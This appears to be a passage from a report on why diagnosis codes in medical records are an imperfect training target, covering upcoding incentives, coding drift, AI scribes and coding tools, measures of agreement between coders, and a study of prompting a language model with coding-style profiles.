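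Some of the increase may have been a correction. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so they had probably been undercoding, and the first four points of the increase only brought them level. Sorting hospitals by growth also exaggerates the contrast, because some of the fast-growing ones will have started unusually low by chance. But catching up can't explain why their rate was one and a half times that of the other hospitals by 2025.

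Transfusions are also an imperfect check, because most mild anaemia does not need one. Under the American test, a course of iron or a repeat blood count would be enough to justify the code.

One insurer therefore audited maternity records at a hospital system where use of the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the condition. This is strong evidence about one extreme hospital system, but not about hospitals in general. The audit also doesn't show whether the coders broke the rules, because a physician's statement is enough to justify a code. If a physician wrote "acute blood loss anaemia" for a mother with slightly low haemoglobin, the code would follow the rules but still mislead a model about her health.

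### Private Medicare plans

Insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans for Medicare patients, also have a reason to want more diagnoses. The government pays the plan a fixed amount per member, multiplied by a risk score that rises with the member's recorded conditions. If a plan gets $12,000 a year for someone with a score of 1.0, it gets $13,200 when additional diagnoses raise the score to 1.1. In traditional Medicare, an office physician's payment depends mainly on the service and hardly at all on the number of chronic diseases listed on the claim.

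Comparing the average risk scores of the two groups would not isolate coding, because people who choose private plans may be healthier or sicker than those who do not. In *Upcoding*, Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton (2020) avoided this problem by studying whole counties, where private plans had grown at different speeds. A county's population stays the same when people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, so its average risk score would also stay the same if both systems coded alike.

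If the share of a county's Medicare enrollees in private plans rises by ten percentage points and the county's average score rises by 1%, that implies scores about 10% higher for the tenth of enrollees who switched. Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans produce scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The method assumes that a county's residents did not become sicker just as private plans expanded there.

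In the plans' defense, fuller coding can be more accurate. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) argue in *Policy brief* that busy clinicians in general omit longstanding conditions and details that the coding rules require, so a rise in diagnoses often reflects facts that were previously missing. Geruso and Layton's estimate is compatible with this because it measures the difference between two ways of coding the same people. Traditional Medicare could be coding too little, private plans too much, or both.

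I think both are likely true, since plans have reason to look for real omissions as well as doubtful diagnoses. Dai and colleagues note that plans raise scores through home visits and reviews of old charts, and that Medicare responded by adjusting private plans' scores for coding intensity. That adjustment corrects the payment but does not change the diagnosis codes. In training data from both systems, the same patient will still have more recorded diseases under one insurer than under the other.

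### The same code list, a few years later

Coding practices also change over time, so a model trained on older records may learn habits that coders have since given up. *Drug-related admissions and hospital-acquired adverse drug events in Germany* (Stausberg and Hasford, 2011) reports that the average number of secondary diagnoses German hospitals recorded per case rose by about a quarter in three years, from 3.5 in 2003 to 4.0 in 2004, 4.1 in 2005 and 4.4 in 2006.

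Stausberg and Hasford suggest that hospitals were recording complications and other conditions more completely and that patients were getting older. Ageing seems too slow to explain most of the increase, especially as the average length of stay hardly changed. Germany was also moving its hospitals to payment by diagnosis group in those years, which probably contributed. The figure fell slightly to 4.3 in 2007, but that year's data came from a voluntary sample of 10% of hospitals, so the drop may not reflect a real change.

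The catalogue changes every year. In 2003 the German version had no code for a dangerous shortage of white blood cells caused by a drug. Once added, the code quickly became one of the most common for drug harm, and in 2006 hospitals used its main version as a secondary diagnosis 14,022 times. A model trained only on records from 2003 would have no examples of it. Recorded drug-related admissions also jumped from 2003 to 2004, partly because of the new code.

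A new ICD version changes thousands of codes at once. Stausberg's comparison of drug harm used 357 codes from the German version of ICD-10 and 525 from ICD-9-CM, which American hospitals still used in 2006. Many codes have no exact counterpart in the other version, so a developer who translates old records into new codes has to guess some of the details.

In four of the nine Canadian provinces that Walker and colleagues studied, the number of diagnoses per visit fell after the change to ICD-10 and did not recover. Changes in local instructions, like those in Alberta, fit this pattern better than coders' unfamiliarity with the new version, which would explain a temporary dip.

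The number of diagnoses a record can hold can also change. English hospitals could record up to seven until April 2002, then 14, and 20 from April 2007. A patient whose diabetes was listed ninth would appear to develop it in 2002, even if she had had it for years.

### AI tools that write notes and suggest codes

Two kinds of software now affect the record before a developer sees it. An AI scribe drafts the note from the conversation between physician and patient. A coding tool uses the notes and test results to propose codes, which a coder may accept or reject. Some newer tools assign codes without a coder. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% to 28% between 2024 and 2026.

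The most direct evidence on diagnoses comes from health systems that adopted scribes. Dai and colleagues cite an oncology practice in Texas where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. At Riverside Health in Virginia, the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards Medicare risk scores rose by 14%. The first figure comes from a conference abstract and the second from the scribe's vendor, and neither shows whether the additional diagnoses were correct.

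Other studies measure something related to diagnoses rather than diagnoses themselves. Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* reports that the research firm Trilliant Health found more high-level outpatient visits at six health systems after they introduced AI scribes. A visit's billing level depends on the complexity of the physician's work, so it can rise without any new diagnosis codes. Trilliant's research chief accepts that better documentation may explain the increase.

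AI scribes can make notes longer or shorter. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a study in which notes became longer. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes in an emergency department became about 690 characters shorter, after adjustment for the type of patient. Notes written there without a scribe averaged about 11,000 characters. A coding model trained on older notes may therefore be given longer notes at one site and shorter notes at another.

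Whether coding intensity has risen is less disputed than why. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that insurers and care providers in a Peterson Health Technology Institute working group agreed that it had risen, particularly as AI scribes became widespread. The institute's report, *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), describes providers adopting AI for notes and codes, and insurers adopting it to review requests to approve treatment.

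Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers attribute much of the rise to AI. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the insurers' association put the added cost at $942 million. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, according to the association's analysis, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). The insurers point out that some of these diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value, which software can find easily. The coder would still need the physician to state the diagnosis, but a tool could prompt the physician to do so.

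The link to AI is still circumstantial. In the March analysis, Wennberg and colleagues sorted hospitals by how much their coding had changed, not by which software they used. They relied on surveys and press releases to show that AI was spreading at the same time. Coding could also have changed because hospitals hired more staff to review records or changed their query policies. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, told reporters that some of the change might be correct coding, although she thought upcoding enabled by technology was more likely.

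The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) rejects the claims as unsubstantiated. It points to other causes, including an ageing population, and to hospitals' legal duty to code properly. Ageing may well matter for hospital patients as a whole, but it can't explain a tripling of anaemia codes among women giving birth.

Researchers could test this better by introducing the software at randomly chosen clinics and having independent experts recode a sample of records from before and after. They could then separate newly captured illnesses from doubtful diagnoses. GAO notes that few independent studies have examined how accurate these tools are, and calls their overall effect on spending uncertain.

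### From one model's output to the next model's labels

Accepted software suggestions become ordinary recorded codes, whether or not they are accurate. For example, a tool proposes D62 after a fall in haemoglobin, the physician confirms it in reply to a query, and the coder adds it to the list. If a developer later exports the hospital's records to train a new model, that D62 will look the same as a code that a coder chose unaided, unless the hospital has kept a log of the software's suggestions.

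The new model then partly learns the old one's tendencies. If the first tool suggested anaemia too often, its successor's training data will show more anaemia in similar patients, and the successor may suggest it even more often. At the fast-growing maternity hospitals, the code appeared in one stay out of 25 in the 2022 claims and in about one out of eight in early 2025. A model trained on the later claims would learn the higher rate, whatever caused the increase.

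Omissions can pass from one model to the next in the same way. A coder under time pressure may rely on the tool's suggested codes and stop searching for conditions it tends to miss. Those conditions then become rarer in the records, and the next model trained on them is even less likely to suggest those conditions. When one company's software both drafts the note and proposes the codes, the text and the labels may also match each other more closely than either matches the patient's condition.

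The studies of scribes and coding tools described here measure diagnoses, billing levels, costs and note length. They do not track AI output into a later model's training data, so they do not estimate how strong this feedback is. Measuring it would require records of which codes the software proposed and which ones people added or removed, and a new expert review of the original notes. If AI also drafted the notes, the experts would need the recorded conversation too, which GAO warns some scribes do not keep.

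## How often do coders disagree about the same record?

Comparisons between hospitals or years mix coders' choices with differences between patients. Researchers can separate the two by giving the same record to several people and comparing the codes they assign. Even expert coders with identical notes routinely disagree, as Shing, Moriarty and colleagues point out in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (2026). It is harder to say how often, because published agreement figures range from less than 20% to more than 98%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

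### Three physicians and a hundred patients

In France the physician who treats the patient also codes the stay. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008) drew 100 records at random from a database of twelve intensive care units and sent each one to two senior physicians at other units to recode. Both had trained in the national coding guidelines. They worked from the treating physician's report, which was two or three pages long, without seeing the original codes. The researchers ignored the order of the codes and compared only the first four characters of each.

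All three physicians agreed on 18% of the codes. Two of the three agreed on another 30%, and the remaining 52% were each chosen by only one physician. Agreement on the principal diagnosis was little better. Both outside physicians matched the treating physician's choice for 34% of patients, one of them did for 35%, and neither did for 31%.

Three intensive care physicians coded the same 100 patients. At least one of them coded shock, a life-threatening fall in blood flow, for 31 patients, but all three did so for only 9. A developer who wanted examples of shock could therefore find 9 or 31, depending on whether all three physicians had to agree or one was enough.

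The outsiders may have disagreed with the original codes because they had only a report, while the treating physicians had seen the patients. That doesn't explain why the outsiders disagreed with each other. None of the three was a professional coder, and intensive care patients often have several organs failing at once, so agreement may well be higher among professional coders on an ordinary ward.

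### One pair of lists, many scores

Suppose a second coder reads the file of the man with the broken hip and overlooks the physician's reply about the anaemia. She finds "hyperglycaemia" in a progress note, so she codes the diabetes as E11.65 (with high blood sugar) instead of E11.9. She also adds E87.6 for low potassium, which the physician had named and treated.

- First coder: S72.141A, D62, I10, E11.9
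- Second coder: S72.141A, I10, E11.65, E87.6

Each measure in the table is in common use, and each gives a different picture of these two lists:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same principal diagnosis | Both chose S72.141A | 100% |
| Identical lists | The lists differ | 0% |
| F1 | 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) | 0.50 |
| Jaccard similarity | 2 shared codes out of 6 distinct ones | 0.33 |
| Jaccard similarity, first three characters only | 3 shared categories out of 5 | 0.60 |
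| Per-code agreement, catalogue of 100 codes | 2 codes both listed + 94 neither listed | 96% |
| Kappa, same catalogue | (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) | 0.48 |

Per-code agreement is high because it counts every code that neither coder listed as an agreement. If it were calculated over the full American catalogue of about 70,000 codes, it would exceed 99.99%, even though the coders would still agree on only half of each other's diagnoses.

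Agreement figures that look alike may use different rules. *RuCCoD* (Nesterov, Sakhovskiy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of Russian diagnosis statements for training coding models. Three medical experts independently coded the same 500 statements, which averaged about three codes each. Agreement was 50%, meaning that at least two experts chose half of all the distinct codes proposed. The French figure of 18% used a stricter rule, which required all three physicians to agree. Under the Russian rule, it would have been 48%.

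### What kappa corrects

Two people who both say "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the record. Cohen's kappa subtracts this lucky agreement:

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if each coder assigned codes at random but used each code at her usual rate. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values above 0.80 "almost perfect".

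In the hip fracture example, each coder assigns 4 of 100 codes. By chance, both would assign a given code with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and both would omit it with probability 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. The chance agreement *e* is the sum of these, 0.923, so 96% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.48.

Kappa also has a drawback, because it depends on how common each answer is. If the catalogue held only ten codes, the same two lists would have a kappa of 0.17. As the catalogue grows, kappa approaches F1, which is 0.50 here.

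*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) gives a real example of similar agreement rates with very different kappas, although the experts were answering questions about cancer patients' records rather than coding them. On one set of questions, they agreed 74.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. On another, they agreed 75.0% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 because 72.5% of the answers were "False".

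For the principal diagnosis, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stays close to the plain percentage because coders choose from thousands of codes and rarely match by luck. Nesterov and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stausberg and colleagues in which hospitals' medical managers agreed on the exact code in 29.2% of comparisons (kappa 0.27) and coding specialists agreed in 46.8% (kappa 0.42).

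When coders decide whether a single code applies, plain agreement can be high just because the code is rare. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses* (2024), Wallnöfer, Burgstaller and colleagues had two physicians code 26,980 lines of text from Swiss patients' diagnosis lists. The physicians agreed on at least 98% of lines for every diagnosis code. But one of them used the type 2 diabetes code for only 217 lines, so a colleague who never used it would have agreed on 99.2% of lines, with a kappa of zero. The actual kappa for that code was 0.91, which is good evidence that the two physicians recognised the same disease.

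### When one coder counts as right

Most hospital studies are audits. An expert recodes the record, and the researchers count every departure from the expert's list as an error.

Zafirah, Nur and colleagues (2018), in *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, had an outside coder audit 464 records from 2013 at a Malaysian teaching hospital. The coder, who had more than 30 years of experience, read the entire case notes, changed the principal diagnosis in 49.8% of records (kappa 0.495) and found errors in the secondary diagnoses in 81.3% (kappa 0.108). Obstetrics and gynaecology had the worst secondary coding, with errors in 93% of records (kappa 0.038). The corrections, which also covered procedures, moved 307 of the 464 patients to a different payment code.

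The Malaysian kappa of 0.108 should not be read as a general estimate for secondary diagnoses, because similar kappas can come from very different error rates. *Impact of Inaccurate Clinical Coding on Financial Outcome* reports a kappa of 0.12 for secondary diagnoses at a hospital in Najran, Saudi Arabia, but the auditor there found inaccurate secondary diagnoses in only 9.9% of records, compared with about four-fifths at the Malaysian hospital. For 90.1% agreement to give a kappa of 0.12, chance agreement must be about 89%, which could happen if nearly every record had the same entry, such as no secondary diagnosis. Chance agreement in Malaysia was about 9%.

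Across many audits, coding accuracy is usually higher than in Malaysia. A 2012 review by Burns and colleagues found a median of 83.2%, with individual results from 50.5% to 97.8%, according to *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* (Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues, 2026). Two coders with that median accuracy would agree on only about 69% of records if their errors were independent and they rarely chose the same wrong code.

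A coder's accuracy can also look high because the coder helped set the standard it is measured against. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* (Farkas and Szarvas, 2008) compares three people who coded the same radiology reports with a set of 45 codes. Any two of them agreed with an F1 of 66% to 76%. They scored 82% to 90% against the majority vote of all three, partly because each had cast one of the votes. A developer who compares a model with "human accuracy" needs to know whether that figure measures agreement between two coders or agreement with a majority vote.

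Auditors also disagree with one another. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (2026), Tran, Tham and colleagues had an emergency physician and a nursing research fellow rate the codes clinicians had assigned to 300 emergency visits in Tasmania. The two reviewers gave the same rating in 69.3% of cases (kappa 0.52), even though both could see the original code, which should have made agreement easier. The physician rated 36 codes incorrect, while the research fellow rated 12 incorrect and more often judged a code acceptable but too general.

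Tran and colleagues then excluded the 92 disputed visits and reported that 66.8% of the remaining codes were correct. Both reviewers called the code correct in only 46% of all 300 visits. The other codes were not necessarily wrong, but an audit that excludes disputed visits leaves out the records most likely to cause problems.

A more detailed checklist does not seem to solve this disagreement. In *Development and Psychometric Validation of a Multidimensional Clinical Coding Quality Assessment Instrument*, Ningsih, Hartono and Hikmayani (2026) gave two trained auditors the same form and the same Indonesian hospital records. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on whether the discharge summary stated the principal diagnosis, but 0.51 on whether the ICD-10 coding was correct. The second estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.82.

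### Longer lists and longer notes

The largest of these double-coding studies comes from clinics for displaced people on the Mexican side of the US border. In *Leveraging Electronic Health Records in International Humanitarian Clinics for Population Health Research* (Draugelis, Hunnewell and colleagues, 2025), two trained volunteer coders independently coded each of 8,460 visits. When both coders assigned a single code, the codes matched in 62.3% of visits. When both assigned several, the full lists matched in 13.7%, partly overlapped in 64.6% and shared no codes in 21.7%.

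Some of that drop is expected because every code in a list has to match. If each of four codes matched as often as the single codes did, the lists would match only 15% of the time (0.623⁴). A low exact-match rate for long lists therefore does not show that the coders were more careless with them.

Coders also agreed less on visits with longer notes. They agreed completely on 75% of visits with at most one word of notes, 34% of those with 2 to 28 words and 14% of those with more than 28. The 75% is weaker evidence of consistent coding than it appears, because the nearly empty notes left little to code and coders often gave them a general code such as "examination without abnormal findings".

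One woman in her sixties had returned about pain in her foot. The first coder listed pain in an unspecified foot and the second listed pain in the right foot, although the published note does not specify which foot. Both also listed weakness. A more experienced third coder, whose decision was final, rejected all these codes and coded a problem with walking. When the first two coders had each assigned one code and disagreed, the third coder chose a code that neither had assigned in 31% of visits.

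### Broader codes

Coders agree more often when they compare less detailed codes. In a second set of Russian records, Nesterov and colleagues found 50% agreement on exact codes and 74% on the broader disease groups. So about half of the disagreement was over the version of a disease rather than the disease itself, for example which of the eight kinds of conjunctivitis under H10 the patient had. Such differences may not matter for a model that predicts whether a patient will develop diabetes, but they matter a great deal for a bill that is valid only with the full code.

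The Swiss physicians used just 105 codes, many covering whole groups of diseases, and reached a kappa of at least 0.81 for 69 of them and between 0.61 and 0.81 for another 28. Agreement was highest for clearly named conditions, such as high blood pressure (0.97) and disorders of blood fats (0.985), and lower for leftover categories like "other diseases of the musculoskeletal system" (0.74).

The two physicians had another advantage besides breadth. They coded one line at a time and had to code every unambiguous diagnosis, whether or not it had affected the patient's care. If a line held only a symptom, a test result or a doubtful diagnosis, they marked it "no diagnosis". They therefore didn't have to decide which secondary diagnoses count or how to handle a "probable" diagnosis, two decisions on which hospital coders disagree. The physicians agreed least often on the "no diagnosis" label,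 at 93%.

Using broad codes does not ensure agreement when the two lists come from different sources. In *Comparing terminology mappings to ICD-10 coded data in Discharge Abstract Database (DAD)*, Sandhu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared coders' lists with clinicians' own problem lists, which software had translated into ICD-10 codes, for 498,834 hospital records in Alberta. Average agreement was 43.4%, even though they compared only the first three characters of each code. The clinicians were keeping a working list for treatment and had not been asked to apply the coders' criteria for what to report.

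### Training and experience

People with little coding practice do poorly. *Large language models as medical code selectors* cites an experiment by Horsky and colleagues in which 23 clinicians coded simulated cases. Only about half of their codes were appropriate, and they often left out secondary diagnoses.

Among professional coders, the evidence that experience improves accuracy is weaker. Azzeri and colleagues checked the principal diagnosis in 445 records from 2023 at a Malaysian teaching hospital. Coders with more than ten years of service were right in 78.9% of records and the others in 74.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points between coders with and without a degree. However, only four people coded the 445 records, so the study was unlikely to detect an effect of experience unless it was large.

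Shared training may matter more than years of service. In the French study, the two outside coders had taken the same course, and they agreed with each other on acute respiratory failure with a kappa of 0.42. Their kappas with the treating physician were only 0.26 and 0.25. However, both outside coders had also read the same report without meeting the patient, which may also explain some of their agreement.

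The Chinese ICD-11 exam described earlier supports the same conclusion. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* reports that 58 coders from different hospitals reached 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for any number of coders, after two days of online training. Their task was much easier than coding a hospital stay, though, because they coded 25 short summaries and diagnostic statements with the help of coding software and did not have to search a long record for conditions worth listing.

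### Access to the full record

Tsopra, Peckham and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of three discharge coding methods*, tested how the information available to a coder affects accuracy, using 107 discharges in England. A coder worked from the discharge summary alone, from the summary and the case notes, or from the summary with a physician's help. The researchers checked each list of codes against one that a senior physician and a coder had drawn up together. With the summary alone, 70% of the diagnosis codes were inaccurate. Adding the case notes reduced this to 58%, and adding a physician's help instead reduced it to 60%.

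In Azzeri and colleagues' audit, coders were right in 81% of records when the discharge summary was complete and in about 40% when it was not. A summary counted as complete if the physician had written out the principal diagnosis clearly and in full. The auditors relied on the same summaries, so where the diagnosis was missing or vague, their own answer must have been partly a judgement too.

These studies suggest that the task affects agreement at least as much as the coder does. Agreement is high when coders translate a clearly stated diagnosis into a broad code, and low when they must also decide which of many conditions in a long record to report. Only Tsopra and colleagues' comparison of source documents varied one of these factors on its own, so it is not yet known how much each contributes.

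### Which figures are out of date?

The radiology figures are based on ICD-9-CM, which American hospitals stopped using for diagnoses in 2015. The French records date from 1998 to 2004, when ICD-10 was fairly new to many hospitals. Burns and colleagues' review is also too old to describe current practice. The exact percentages from all three sources therefore deserve little weight today.

Coders still disagree about how to code the same record. The border clinics' records are from 2021 and 2022, the Tasmanian ones are from January 2024, and both studies used forms of ICD-10.

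In Malaysia, accuracy for the principal diagnosis was about 50% in records from 2013 and 76% in records from 2023. Part of the improvement may come from a difference in how the records were audited. The earlier auditor read the entire case notes, while the later ones checked the codes against the discharge summary, which gave them fewer chances to find something the coder had missed.

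## Is the disagreement error, or are several codings correct?

When two coders assign different codes to the same record, one of them may have made a mistake, or the coding rules may allow both lists. Developers need to know which, because an expert can correct a mistake, but if both lists are correct and the test data contains only one, a model that produces the other will receive a lower score.

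### The case for error and the case for choice

On the first view, each record has one correct code list. Coders differ because they overlook a line, misread a rule or lack training, and better coders would agree. This view has some support in American law, which requires all coders to follow the same official guidelines.

So does MDACE, a set of 354 MIMIC charts that experts coded with links to the supporting text. *Code Like Humans* (2025) gives their agreement as 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha for hospital charts and 0.96 for physicians' billing charts. However, these figures measure agreement after the experts had settled their differences through adjudication. Experts can settle a difference by spotting a mistake or by adopting one convention where the rules allow several.

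Some current research assumes that the disagreement is error. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) treats MIMIC-IV as large but noisy training data and measures "true coding performance" on MDACE and a set of outpatient notes that experts coded.

The second view comes from general research on labelled language data. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. Assuming one right answer makes sense when people decide whether a photo shows a bird, but much less when they decide whether a comment is toxic. Plank treats errors, such as slips of attention, as a separate problem and considers telling the two apart an open challenge.

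Clinical coding falls somewhere between identifying a bird, which has one correct answer, and judging whether a comment is toxic, where people can reasonably disagree. American coders have 121 pages of official guidelines, so a coder's sincere preference is not enough to make a code correct. But the guidelines leave some decisions to judgement, such as whether a condition affected the patient's care.

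### The same notes, coded twice

Shing and colleagues at Amazon tested the second view on ACI-Bench, a public set of 207 outpatient notes. Software produced the notes by summarising simulated conversations between physicians and patients, and medical experts corrected the summaries.

Two groups had separately added ICD codes to these notes. Das Baksi, Soba and colleagues (2024), in *MedCodER*, used one expert coder. Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, had two experts code each note and an arbitrator settle their differences. On the 110 notes that Shing and colleagues compared, the two groups' codes had an average Jaccard similarity of 73%.

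They then asked two clinical coders to audit every code on both lists. The auditors marked each code as defensible or not and gave a reason for every rejection. They accepted 202 of the 225 adjudicated codes (89.8%) and 197 of the 228 single-coder codes (86.4%). Without the rejected codes, the similarity of the two lists rose only to 77%.

The rise was small partly because some rejected codes must have been on both lists, and removing a shared code does not bring two lists closer together. If all the notes are pooled, the lists would have had about 191 codes in common before the audit and 71 that appeared on only one of them. About 52 of those 71 would remain afterwards, so the auditors seem to have rejected roughly a quarter of the disputed codes and accepted the rest. These counts are approximate because the published similarity is an average over notes.

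Shing was also a joint first author of Yuan and colleagues' paper, which interpreted the same difference the other way. The paper described the single-coder codes as "less consistent" and reported that outside clinical experts had rated the adjudicated codes higher. In the later audit, the adjudicated list did better by only 3.4 percentage points, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Nobody billed for the simulated visits, so payment cannot have influenced these lists directly, though the coders may have brought habits from paid work. Shing and colleagues do not try to explain where such habits come from.

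### What the audit could not detect

The auditors judged the codes on each list but not the omissions. Suppose one coder lists a patient's diabetes and the other overlooks it. The auditors approve the diabetes code and find nothing wrong with the other list, so the difference remains. Shing and colleagues conclude that the disagreement left after the audit is a matter of coding style, but some of it could just as well be undercoding.

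In one of their own examples, two coders read the same note about a patient with constipation and chose entirely different codes. A professional auditor judged all four codes defensible.

| Condition | First coder | Second coder | What the American rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | K59.09, other constipation | K59.00, constipation, unspecified | "Other" if the record gives a detail that has no code of its own, "unspecified" if it gives too little detail |
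| No COVID-19 vaccine | Z28.310 | Not listed | The code is optional |
| Quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) | Not listed | G82.50 | A code if the condition required or affected care |

The Jaccard similarity and F1 of these lists are both zero, even though both coders recognised the constipation.

Only the vaccination code is plainly optional, because CMS and NCHS write that it "may be assigned". The two constipation codes have different conditions of use, so at most one should fit, although coders could reasonably disagree about whether a phrase in the note counts as extra detail. Quadriplegia often contributes to constipation. If the quadriplegia affected this patient's treatment, the first coder left out a required code, and an audit of listed codes would not have found the omission.

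### A model with a place for style

A standard coding model estimates the probability of a code given the note. Shing and colleagues add a second condition:

*p*(code | note, ψ)

In this model, ψ (psi) is the coding style, a coder's or site's policy on what to list and how much documentation to require. The guidelines determine which codes are possible for a note, and the style determines which of those the coder chooses. A prediction that differs from the answer key may therefore be correct in another style.

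After inspecting data and talking to professional coders, they wrote a rubric that measures style on ten dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5. Six dimensions concern diagnoses, and the other four concern CPT codes, which American physicians use to bill for procedures and services. A language model reads 50 to 150 notes from a dataset together with their codes and scores each note on the dimensions that apply. The average scores form the dataset's style profile.

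These are the six diagnosis dimensions, with average scores for the two ACI-Bench lists and for MIMIC-IV:

| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 5 | Adjudicated list | Single-coder list | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem scope | Chief complaint only | Every documented problem | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Inference | Only conditions named outright | Conditions inferred from tests, drugs or context | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
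| Administrative codes | None | All that apply | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Specificity | Always unspecified | Most specific code that can be inferred | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Active management | Only if treatment changed | Any documented condition | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Other illnesses | Only those in focus | All that are mentioned | 1.8 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

One ACI-Bench note describes a 62-year-old man with worsening heart failure. The physician prescribes a drug for it, orders a blood test for his diabetes, refers him to psychiatry for depression and leaves his reflux medication unchanged. With a problem-scope score of 1, a coder would list only the heart failure. With a score of 3, she would add the diabetes and depression because the physician acted on them, and with a score of 5, she would also list the reflux.

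### Can a description of style improve a model's score?

For the main experiment, Shing and colleagues turned each profile into written instructions and gave them to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 along with the note. They did not train the model. As controls, they tried profiles with every score set to 1 or to 5.

Besides the two ACI-Bench lists, they used three datasets: outpatient notes summarised from conversations, ordinary outpatient notes from several hospitals, and a sample of MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. The table gives the average F1 per visit or stay, on a scale from 0 to 100. The "better prompt" was their best attempt at general coding instructions without a style profile.

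| Instructions | Conversation notes | Multi-hospital notes | ACI-Bench, adjudicated | ACI-Bench, single coder | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 44.5 | 28.8 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| Basic prompt, matching style | 59.1 | 55.2 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Basic prompt, all scores 1 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 10.7 |
| Basic prompt, all scores 5 | 31.0 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 38.4 |
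| Better prompt | 57.0 | 38.5 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 45.5 |
| Better prompt, matching style | 59.8 | 56.1 | 65.7 | 64.1 | 46.5 |

The matching profile raised F1 by 15 to 26 points on all four outpatient sets. The extreme profiles also changed the scores sharply, so the model was following the instructions. A developer can therefore match a clinic's recorded codes much more closely by giving the model a short description of the clinic's coding habits.

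The gains may not measure differences in style between coders. On the multi-hospital notes, the matching profile added 26.4 points, but setting every score to 1 added 22.3, so most of the improvement there came from telling the model to list less.

Language models tend to list too many codes by default. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier models coded symptoms that a listed disease already explained, as well as suspected conditions in outpatients. Both are errors under American coding rules. Instructions that prevent these errors would raise F1 even if every human coder had the same style.

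The effect of the better prompt supports the same conclusion. Across the four outpatient sets, the prompt raised the average F1 from 39.2 to 51.0, while the matching profile raised it to 60.0, so general instructions achieved more than half of the gain without any profile. Yuan and colleagues had seen a similar effect with an older model, Sonnet 3.5. Its F1 on their notes rose from 39.8 to 55.6 when they added detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step.

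When Shing and colleagues added the matching profile to the better prompt, F1 rose by only 3 to 5 points on three of the outpatient sets, but by 17.6 points on the multi-hospital notes. The multi-hospital codes came from a mixture of sources, possibly including AI tools, so that set's profile can hardly describe the policy of one coder or one hospital. The profile may mainly reflect how short the code lists were.

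They call their results a lower bound on what modelling style can recover. That would hold if the profile only conveyed style, but it probably also corrects the model's own mistakes. On the other side, the better prompt may itself contain conventions that suit these datasets. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate general coding knowledge from local habit.

Two published coding methods also improved with a matching profile. Across all five datasets, the scores of four methods rose from between 39 and 49 to between 52 and 56. All four used the same language model, so it is not surprising that their scores converged once they had the same additional instructions. The profile helped much less with CPT codes, raising scores by 5.4 points on the conversation notes and lowering them by 1.6 on the multi-hospital notes.

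A comparison with the human coders suggests that the model still makes errors. The two ACI-Bench lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 73%, which puts their average F1 between 73 and 84. With a matching profile and the basic prompt, the model's F1 was 69.6 against the adjudicated list and 65.9 against the single-coder list. The human coders agreed with each other more closely than the model agreed with either of them, even though they had no style profile.

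### Hospital stays and the limits of the rubric

On MIMIC-IV, the matching profile lowered F1 slightly, from 48.8 to 46.1. Shing and colleagues suspect the rubric caused the drop, because they built it from outpatient notes with an average of 2.3 codes each. The MIMIC-IV stays averaged 14.5 codes, so the profile for these stays was near the top of several scales and gave little information about how hospital coders choose among a dozen secondary diagnoses.

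Missing information may also matter, because the hospital's coders worked from the full record and the model was given only the discharge summary. Whatever the reason, the study gives no evidence that a style profile helps on long hospital records.

### Two lists with nearly the same profile

The ACI-Bench lists should be the cleanest test of coding style because the notes are identical. The other datasets differ in their patients as well as their coders. When Shing and colleagues plotted the diagnosis scores of individual visits, the datasets were concentrated in different regions but overlapped considerably, and some of the difference could come from the kinds of visits they contained.

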